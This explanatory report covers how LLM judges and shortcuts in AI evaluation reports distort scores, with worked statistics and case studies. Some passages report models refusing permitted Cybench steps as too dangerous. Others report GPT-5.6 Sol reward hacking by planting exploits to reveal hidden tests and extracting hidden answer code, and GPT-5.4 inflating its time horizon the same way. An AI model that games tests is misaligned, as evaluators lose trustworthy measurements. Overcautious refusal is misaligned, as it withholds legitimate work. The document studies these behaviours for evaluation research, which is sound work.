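# Disclosing LLM-based scoring and time-limited shortcuts in AI evaluation reports

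## What an evaluation report claims and where language models do the scoring

An evaluation report explains how its authors tested an AI system, what the system scored and what they think the score shows. AI developers publish these reports when they release a model, often many at once in a long document called a system card or model card. Government institutes, universities and independent testing groups also publish them. Customers read them to choose between products, and regulators and researchers check them for signs that a model could do serious harm.

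Many of the scores in these reports come from a second language model. Evaluators give it the tested model's answer, usually with written criteria, and record its verdict. This second model is called an LLM (large language model) judge or an autograder. Like any grader, it makes mistakes, and readers can allow for them only if the report describes the judge and how it was checked.

### From tasks to a headline score

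*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools such as a program for running code, can replicate AI research. It has 20 items (an item is one question or task in an evaluation), each of which is a paper from a 2024 machine-learning conference. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications and has to write code that reproduces the results, without looking at the original authors' code. The transcript is the record of everything the agent writes and does. After the agent finishes, the evaluators run its code on a fresh machine so that numbers it typed in do not pass for results.

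Grading follows a rubric, the written criteria for scoring an output. Each PaperBench rubric is a tree that splits "replicate this paper" into smaller and smaller requirements, ending in pass-or-fail criteria. There are 8,316 of these criteria across the 20 papers, and an LLM judge scores each one 1 or 0. Each heading's score is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it. For example, if a heading has two criteria with weights of 3 and 1, and the code meets only the heavier one, the heading scores 0.75. The score at the top of the tree is the paper's score, and the headline result is the average over all papers. The best agent in the original study scored 21.0%. Starace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, offered the benchmark as a measure of model autonomy for the frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to assess severe risks.

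People made choices at nearly every point on that path. They picked the papers, spent weeks on each rubric with one of the paper's authors, and set the weights by importance rather than difficulty. They had the judge rank the files by relevance and read only the top ten, because it often could not take in a whole submission. They disqualified 10 of 646 runs because the agents had used forbidden web pages. People also have to judge how much autonomy a score of 21% of the weighted criteria shows, since no grader does this.

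The same verdicts from an LLM judge can produce very different scores, depending on how a report combines them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a legal benchmark in which an LLM judge checks the model's work on each task against a list of expert-written criteria, typically about 56. Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the criteria on average, but it met every criterion on only 19.09% of the tasks. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the model much better at legal work than a reader who saw only the second.

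### Exact match, programs, people and judges

Some items need no LLM judge. In a multiple-choice test, the scorer compares the model's letter with the answer key. In the security benchmark Cybench, the agent succeeds if it finds and submits the correct hidden string, called the "flag". A program can also check the effects of an agent's actions. In AutomationBench, one of the tests in the same Anthropic card, an agent carries out office workflows in a simulated company, and software then checks whether the right customer records changed.

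These methods give the same verdict every time, but the verdict can still mislead. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, ran the 40 Cybench tasks ten times each and got unexpectedly low scores. They read some of the transcripts and found that the agent had sometimes refused key steps as too dangerous. The flag check worked correctly, but it recorded these refusals as failures, so the score understated what the model could do.

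Open-ended items, such as a legal memo or a research plan, have many acceptable answers, and the choice of scorer is mostly between people and LLM judges. Human scores vary too. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts ranked unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an experimental automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Although these rates look close, OpenAI described the grader as limited and computed the headline win rates from the experts' rankings.

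Agreement with human graders may also be too weak a test. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, takes its definition of grading from law, where a grader must apply a stated standard and justify the result as well as agree with human graders. On that view, a judge that works through a rubric is easier to defend than one that returns only a mark, because a reader can see which criterion an answer failed. The survey also identifies writing a rubric for the specific task as the most effective way to get automatic and human graders to agree.

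*Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan), warns that deciding to automate draws evaluators towards whatever machines can score easily, so they may end up measuring a convenient substitute for what they cared about. The guide recommends treating automated grading as a design decision in its own right and checking the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample.

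### The other jobs language models do

Grading is the most visible use of a language model in an evaluation, but evaluators may use one at almost any stage. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes models that help select cases by checking patient records against inclusion criteria. In Anthropic's safety tests, an older Claude model played the user, following a persona and tactics that the company's policy experts had written.

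Language models are also commonly used to classify refusals. Dubois and colleagues first tried to count refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but missed many because models phrase refusals in varied ways. A language model can read for meaning instead, but Canada's innovation department (ISED) warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that a judge that counts refusals may misclassify outputs systematically, which skews the result in one direction.

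Language models also search transcripts for cheating, often called reward hacking, in which a tested model gains credit by exploiting the task or the scorer instead of doing the work. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the method used by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Three reviewer models receive the transcript, a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, the original score and the intended solution. Each returns the categories of cheating that apply, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI counted a detection when the average confidence reached 5. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI published.

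Less formally, evaluators paste a long log into a chat window and ask for a summary, or ask why an agent failed. A model can also help draft or review the report. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal discussion channels and asked whether a near-final draft of the card's section on alignment, which covers unwanted behaviour such as deception, was a fair account. The model's review described the draft as accurate but listed some omissions, and Anthropic published it with a reply. The company calls this an experimental source of assurance. That description seems right, since the review came from an earlier model by the same developer.

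It matters whether a report says its language models graded answers, scanned for cheating, or wrote summaries, because mistakes in each job have different effects. A grading error changes a score directly. If a model scanning for cheating misses a case, a false success stays in the total. A poor summary may distort only the explanation and leave every number intact. Readers can't tell which of these errors are possible from a sentence such as "we used language models in our evaluation."

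### Why evaluators use judges and take shortcuts

Evaluators use LLM judges mainly to save time and money. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade a single PaperBench submission, while their judge did it for about $66. Each expert comparison in GDPval took over an hour. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) gives the same reason for its automated grader, which could score many more submissions than people could. The paper also acknowledges that LLM judges have known biases, including a preference for longer answers.

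Reading transcripts is slower still. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an analysis of 6,390 transcripts and notes that many of those the institute's tests produce run to the equivalent of dozens of pages. Nobody reads all of that, and although people can read a small sample, CAISI points out that spot checks may miss behaviour as infrequent as cheating. Evaluators who want to find rare events therefore have a reason to use a model besides saving money.

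A shortcut is a cheaper or faster step that evaluators take in place of the one their claim calls for. Many shortcuts are sensible. PaperBench has a light version that grades only whether the code looks right, without running it, which cuts the cost of grading by about 85%. Starace and colleagues state that it is less robust and that its scores correlate only weakly with the full ones (0.48 for one model, where 1 would be perfect). Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 1,000 of the 17,900 files in a design benchmark and explained that scores on this subset had historically stayed close to scores on the full set. In both cases, readers know what the evaluators skipped and have some basis for deciding whether it matters.

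Release schedules also put pressure on evaluators. They can't test the final version of a model until training ends, so much of their work has to fit between then and the launch. Anthropic published four system cards in twelve weeks in 2026: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, Claude Opus 5 on July 24, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The last runs to more than 200 pages and notes that results on one reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, "were not available at the time of release". These dates do not prove that anyone dropped a check, but human review is usually the slowest step, and so the obvious one to cut when a launch date is fixed. Outside testers face a similar problem because they often have less money and computing power than developers.

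### Three questions that readers confuse

The quality of an evaluation depends on what the evaluators did. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example. The independent evaluator METR estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The 13-hour estimate would have looked just as reliable if METR had published it without the review.

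How well a team checks its LLM judge is separate from how well it reports those checks. ISED asks evaluators to disclose the judge's model version and prompt, and how far people audited its verdicts. A team can check the judge carefully and never mention it, or can state openly that nobody checked the judge, which is good reporting of a weak evaluation. Reporting conventions are still new. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has separate criteria for human and automated grading, but CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

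A sound, fully documented score can still fail to support the conclusion drawn from it. OpenAI's playbook separates claims about what a model can do at its best from claims about how two models compare. Giving both models the same plain set-up is fair for a comparison, but it may understate what either could do with better tools. Disputes over risk are often about whether the conclusion follows from the results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that its newest model had not crossed a further biological-risk threshold, but rejected its conclusion on a threshold for automated AI research. He cited an outside estimate that AI was already speeding up such research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. He also objected to the reporting, because the biology section did not make clear what result would have crossed the threshold.

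### A report with a 60% score

In an invented evaluation report, a model attempted 400 open-ended tasks once each. A language model graded each output as correct or incorrect against a rubric and marked 240 correct, giving a headline score of 60%. The report describes the tasks and mentions that a language model did the grading, but includes nothing about how anyone checked that grader.

The 60% is a raw score, meaning the share of outputs that the judge marked correct, with no allowance for its errors. The published page would be identical whether two specialists had graded a sample of the outputs and almost always agreed with the judge, the team had planned such a comparison but launched before doing it, or nobody had opened a transcript. If the report goes on to conclude that the model "succeeds at most tasks of this kind", that conclusion rests on a ten-point margin above one half, and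 a lenient judge could account for all of it.

A specialist could have checked the scoring by grading a random sample of 40 tasks by hand. At an hour per output, that would take one 40-hour week, compared with ten weeks for all 400 tasks.

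## How a grader's errors change the reported score

An LLM judge can fail a correct output, which lowers the score, or pass an incorrect one, which raises it. To work out how far the 60% in the invented report is from the true score, a reader needs to know how often the judge makes each mistake. Sensitivity (q1) is the share of correct outputs that the judge marks correct, and specificity (q0) is the share of incorrect outputs that it marks incorrect.

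"Truly" here means "according to careful human graders." *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and sets aside cases where people disagree.

### From the true score to the raw score

Let θ be the true share of outputs that are correct. The judge passes a share q1 of those. It also passes a share 1 − q0 of the incorrect ones. The raw score to expect is therefore

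p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Suppose the judge in the invented report has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the model really gets 200 of the 400 tasks right. The judge passes 180 of the 200 correct outputs and 60 of the 200 wrong ones, which makes 240 passes, or 60%. The model succeeds at only half the tasks, so the report's claim that it "succeeds at most tasks of this kind" is false.

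With this judge's error rates, the raw score is p = 0.3 + 0.6θ, where θ is the true score. A model that got everything wrong would therefore score 30%, and one that got everything right would score 90%. The raw score is too high when the true score is below 75% and too low when it is above.

The judge's errors also shrink the measured differences between models. If one model truly gets 50% right and another 60%, their raw scores are 60% and 66%, so the gap falls from ten points to six. With 400 items for each model, the 95% margin on the difference between their raw scores is nearly seven points. The six-point gap is within that margin and could be due to chance, although a ten-point gap would have exceeded it.

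### Undoing the errors

Anyone who knows the two error rates can run the formula backwards:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

For the invented report, this gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines instead treat the judge's verdicts as ground truth or apply rule-of-thumb fixes. If nobody has measured the error rates, plausible limits on them still give a range for the true score.

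The correction becomes unstable when its denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is small. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes correct and incorrect outputs equally often. When J is 0, the verdicts carry no information about correctness and the formula divides by zero. When J is between 0 and 1, the correction multiplies any error in the raw score by 1/J, so a one-point error becomes about 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and ten points when J is 0.1.

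Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two judges on several school subjects and got values as low as 0.09 and as high as 0.67.

A corrected score can be impossible. If the judge in the invented report had passed only 25% of outputs, the formula would give a true score of −8%, because this judge should pass 30% of outputs even from a model that gets everything wrong. Lee and colleagues' code resets such results to zero. They still matter to readers because they can mean that the evaluators measured the error rates on a different kind of output than the one being scored.

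### How much uncertainty the correction adds

Evaluators have to estimate the error rates from a sample, and this adds uncertainty of its own. Suppose they measured sensitivity on 100 correct outputs and specificity on 100 incorrect ones, all labelled by people. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

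where n is the number of judged items (400), and m0 and m1 are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs with human labels (100 each). The three terms in the top line come to about 0.0006, 0.0005 and 0.0002. Dividing by 0.6² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 6.1 points, so the 95% interval is 50% plus or minus 12.

The usual interval around the raw score, 60% plus or minus 5 points, looks much more precise but doesn't contain the true score. Running the judge on more tasks would help, but even with unlimited tasks, uncertainty about its error rates would leave a margin of about nine points.

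Lee and colleagues tested this by simulating 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true scores, using the same error rates as the example. The corrected interval contained the true score about 95% of the time, while the interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few of the 21 values.

The researchers also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the researchers measured its error rates against a random 10% of the human votes. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate most competing products.

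Evaluators who can get 200 human labels might do better to use them to score the model directly. In the invented report, if specialists graded a random 200 of the model's outputs and ignored the judge, they would get 50% plus or minus 7 points, a smaller margin of error than the corrected score's 12.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is the better choice. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and higher if the true score is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The correction is therefore most useful when the judge is very accurate or researchers can reuse the same labels for many evaluations.

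One specialist could produce forty labels in a week, which would leave the corrected score with a margin of error of around 22 points. That would be enough to detect a very lenient judge, but not to determine whether the model succeeds at more than half of its tasks.

### Combining human labels with the judge's verdicts

Prediction-powered inference also combines human and judge verdicts. The evaluators average the judge's verdicts over many outputs, then adjust by the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a labelled sample. Suppose specialists grade 200 of the 400 outputs in the invented report and pass 100, while the judge passes 120 of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on that sample is ten points higher than the specialists', so the estimate drops from 60% to 50%.

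A refined version, called PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they track the human ones poorly. If the judge is useless, the estimate falls back on the human labels alone. In the invented report this version does slightly better than ignoring the judge:

| How the evaluators estimate the score | Human labels | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0 | 60% | ±5 points |
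| Judge, corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 200 | 50% | ±12 points |
| Specialists alone | 200 | 50% | ±7 points |
| Specialists and judge, with PPI++ | 200 | 50% | ±6 points |

The small gain in the last row is typical. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that if people label a random selection of outputs, no unbiased method can increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of more than 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. In the invented report ρ² is 0.375, so the judge could increase the effective number of labels by a factor of at most 1.6, however many outputs it graded.

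The main result is that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 when the judge grades outputs correctly at least half the time but no more often than the tested model completes tasks correctly. The judge can then at most double the value of the labels. For example, if a model gets 90% of tasks right and a judge is wrong on 10% of outputs, the judge makes as many mistakes as the model does, so its verdicts are a poor guide to where the model failed.

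Dorner and colleagues checked this on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. The gain was usually below two, often well below. It rose above two when the strongest judges of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The proof doesn't depend on these models, which are now old.

This assumes the judge's task is about as hard as the model's. Checking an answer against a detailed expert rubric may be much easier than writing the answer, in which case a judge could save more. The rubric is therefore worth describing in a report on a new frontier model, which may well be stronger than its judge.

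### When the errors differ between models

So far the judge has had the same error rates on every model. Now suppose models A and B both truly get 50% right. The judge grades A with the usual sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7. B writes longer and more polished answers, and on these the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.6. A's raw score is 60%. B's is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 67.5%.

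The report would show B ahead by 7.5 points when there is no difference, and adding more items would make the false gap look more certain.

Researchers have documented several biases that could produce such differences. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats them all as one problem, in which the judge's confidence departs from what people prefer in an identifiable group of comparisons, such as those where one answer is much longer. This is a useful way to think about the evidence on self-preference, position and length.

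**Self-preference.** A judge may favour outputs from its own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all the answers without seeing which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven.

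Every judge favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown on the same 200 questions. Removing the rubric also made little difference.

The effect on a rubric score is harder to predict. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, yet gave them rubric scores 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Readers therefore can't use a finding about rankings to work out whether a pass rate is too high or too low. Ansari and colleagues say doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that the judges disagree systematically, but not which of them is right.

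Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the earlier evidence for self-preference is evidence of confusion. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, and may pick its own wrong answer more or less at random. To test this, they had each judge compare a better answer with its own inferior answer, and with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

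They repeated the experiments of four earlier papers this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, favoured its own inferior answers 39% of the time on AlpacaEval, but only 6.8 percentage points of that were specific to its own answers.

These results don't fully explain away Ansari and colleagues' finding. GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers almost three positions higher than its peers did, even though those answers ranked near the middle of the list, where random mistakes should move an answer down about as often as up. The two explanations also affect reported scores differently. A judge that merely makes mistakes on hard questions passes too many wrong answers from all models, which mostly shrinks the gaps between them, while real self-preference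 raises one model's score and can give it the wrong rank.

**Position.** When a judge compares two answers side by side, their order can decide which one wins. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of machine-written summaries where swapping the order changed the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 of these, and in 794 it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 and favoured the second summary much less strongly. The invented report avoids this problem because its judge grades one output at a time.

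The direction of position bias can differ between evaluations even for the same model. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second summary in that study, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The sample is small, but the reversal is a reason not to reuse a position correction from one evaluation in another.

More capable judges are still affected by the order in which they see the options. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tested whether models could tell original research designs from versions with a planted flaw, found one of the most visible position effects in Claude Opus 4.6. Verdicts that change when the order is swapped are of little use. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference answer on 60–69% of pairs where their verdict stayed the same after a swap, but on only 47–51% of pairs where it changed.

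However, some published figures for position bias are probably too high. Evaluators can save computation by reading a verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first word instead of letting it write a reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs where the judge had not opened with a verdict. Swapping the order within each pair flipped 89.7% of the verdicts read from first-word probabilities, compared with 47.5% of those read after the judge wrote its reply.

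Showing each pair of answers in both orders, or in random order, stops one model from always getting the favored position. It doesn't make the judge more accurate when the two answers are close in quality.

Longer answers tend to score better. In Ansari and colleagues' medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, after controlling for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. In simulated patient consultations, the rise was 1.66 to 3 places.

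Subtracting the effect of length from a judge's scores can make them less accurate, because longer answers are sometimes better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that people also gave higher scores to longer summaries in one dataset, and that correcting for length made it harder to pick out the best ones. The correction helped on another dataset, where the human verdicts did not favour length. Judges also differ in this bias, which *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found in three judges but not in a fourth.

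Evaluators need human labels to tell whether the judge passes long wrong answers more often than short wrong ones. If it does, its specificity depends on answer length, and a wordy model's score will be too high.

### When one set of labels can serve several models

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators want to measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every model they test. Lee and colleagues showed that this can work even when the models differ in ability. In their simulation, the tested model's true score was fixed at 50%, while the labelled sample's ranged from 25% to 75%. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity stayed accurate, but prediction-powered inference did not because the average gap between human and judge verdicts changes with the share of correct answers.

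The proof assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model, which does not hold for models A and B above. Correcting B's raw score of 67.5% with the judge's error rates on A gives 62.5%, which widens the false gap between the two models from 7.5 points to 12.5.

Fiedler tested the condition on real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Fiedler gave the judges each model's reasoning without its final answer, and they graded whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Because the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler knew the true scores. The shared correction used only labels from Qwen's answers, as a team might do when it has no budget to label a new model's answers.

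The results below are for one of the judges, Mistral Large. Each figure is Gemma's score minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject | True gap | Raw gap | Corrected with Qwen's labels | PPI++ with labels from both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

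In biology, Gemma was the better model, but its raw score was well below Qwen's, and applying the same correction to both models made the error much larger. The judge had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. Labelling answers from both models and correcting each score separately removed the false certainty, but the judge's J on Gemma's answers was so low (0.09) that the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly placed Gemma ahead but overestimated the gap.

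Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing labels. If the confidence interval for the difference in J excludes zero, as it did in biology, evaluators shouldn't share labels. Sharing can still distort the comparison when the interval includes zero. That happened in maths, where the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead although the models were almost tied.

J can also hide the problem because it adds sensitivity and specificity. A judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 on one model, and 0.8 and 0.8 on another, has a J of 0.6 on both. If both models truly get 50% right, their raw scores will be 60% and 50%. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer, and Fiedler's checklist includes reporting both.

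Checking every model requires labels for every model, which reduces the saving. Once the error rates prove stable for a judge and a group of models, evaluators can reuse them in later tests of that group. They need to check the rates again for a new model from a different developer with a different writing style.

### Whether rankings survive a noisy judge

A judge's errors can shift every model's score by a similar amount and leave the comparison between models mostly intact. People often raise this in reply to concerns about judge errors, arguing that readers mostly care which model is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) predicted that absolute scores would shift more than head-to-head results when the judge changes. On Fiedler's law questions, Mistral Large gave Gemma 72% when its true score was 33%, and Qwen 70% when its true score was 31%. Both scores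 were more than double the true ones, but the gap between them was almost exactly right.

Under the formula, a model with a higher true score always has a higher expected raw score if sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model and J is above zero. But the judge's errors shrink the gaps between models' scores, so the evaluation needs enough items to detect the order.

If the grader's error rates differ between models, the ranking is still correct when the expected error in every score is less than half the smallest true gap between models, as Dorner and colleagues proved. Leading models are often only a few points apart, so even a small error can exceed this limit. High overall agreement with people doesn't guarantee that the errors are small enough, because a grader that agrees with people 80% of the time can still produce a score that is 20 points too high or too low.

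A judge's errors are especially likely to differ between models when it has no answer key and is weaker than the models it grades. For example, a judge might mark yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, while the models it grades get right everything it gets right, and more. The judge is wrong on those extra questions, so it marks the models' correct answers as mistakes. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reverses the whole ranking, putting the best model last. In a more realistic test, they graded the top ten models on MMLU against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time. The order changed a lot, though it didn't fully reverse.

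In Lee and colleagues' data from Chatbot Arena, whether an LLM judge reproduced the human ranking of models depended heavily on which judge was used. They ranked six models by human votes and checked how often each judge's verdicts gave exactly the same order over 100 random splits of the data. The raw scores matched the human order in 86% of splits with GPT-4.1 as judge, 7% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and none with Gemini 3 Flash.

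Correcting for sensitivity and specificity raised the last two figures to 40% and 37%, but it lowered the rate for GPT-4.1 from 86% to 46%, because error rates estimated from a tenth of the data added more noise than the correction removed. When the researchers used 40% of the data to estimate the error rates, the corrected scores gave the right order 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the raw scores. A team with a good judge and few labels may therefore get a better ranking from raw scores, as long as it has checked that the judge's errors are similar across the models.

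## Published results that changed when the scoring was examined

Evaluators and outside reviewers have re-examined the scoring of several prominent results and found that another reasonable scoring choice gave a very different figure. The scorers included software tests, answer keys and human experts as well as language models. These cases came to light because someone checked, so they show how much a score can change but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

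### Whether cheating counts as success

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model that summer. The main measure was the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an agent's time horizon. METR runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

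METR's standard method, which counts every detected cheating attempt as a failure, gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). When METR counted those attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours).

METR uses "cheating" here to mean essentially reward hacking. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

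A made-up example shows why the estimates are so far apart. Suppose a model passes half of all eight-hour tasks, so its time horizon is eight hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. If counting its cheating as success raises its pass rate on eight-hour tasks to 80%, its odds on them become four to one. The task length then has to double twice before the odds are even, so the time horizon becomes 32 hours. With a pass rate of 94%, it would be about 125 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Sol's two higher estimates are far above that.

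Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model did the task as set, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating makes the estimate too high if models cheat mostly on tasks they can't solve, because most of the discarded attempts would have been failures. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports evidence that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

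All three figures depend on finding the cheating. In METR's usual process, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and METR's staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to rescore them. Unflagged cheating still counts as success, so even 11.3 hours could be an overestimate.

METR published all three estimates but considered none of them a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It reported that the detected cheating rate was higher than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, although its summary does not give the rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) also gave all three figures and explained the difference.

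METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below "High", the next threshold down. METR's post, which OpenAI reviewed before publication, therefore doesn't confirm that lower rating.

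GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers removed successes due to reward hacking. Both estimates are within the range that METR considers reliable, and METR settled on one of them. According to METR, the thousand or so runs in an evaluation could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process, including human review and repairs to broken tasks, typically takes at least one or two weeks. A team that had to publish as soon as the runs finished would have had only the 13-hour figure.

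OpenAI uses this case to argue that reports should show which apparent successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgment.

### Code that passes its tests

Many coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the model's code passes automatic tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared this scoring with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model.

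The agent's success rate was 38%, give or take 19 points, on tests written by the developers who had originally done the work. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted without substantial further work.

Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. One still got the core function wrong, three had inadequate documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do a task from scratch, so the agent saved some work even though its success rate under human review was zero.

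METR published both results and cautioned that the sample was small, the reviewers were not the projects' own developers, and both projects have unusually strict standards for documentation and testing.

A larger follow-up dealt with some of these problems. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide which code a project accepts) reviewed 296 AI-written submissions to three projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software issues. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each submission.

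METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. Before METR adjusted for this, the models' scores averaged 34.9 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. It then divided the maintainers' approval rates by 68%, so 34% approval became 50%, and the gap shrank to 24.2 points. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI submissions that passed the tests.

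METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid code. Maintainers reviewed 31 submissions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid code for only one issue. The tests therefore had high sensitivity but low specificity as a measure of code that a project would accept, which makes the score too high.

These results don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current models. But readers can't estimate that gap from an ordinary SWE-bench report, even one that describes the tests accurately, because doing so requires someone to review the code.

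The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests failed working code because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked too little and passed incomplete fixes.

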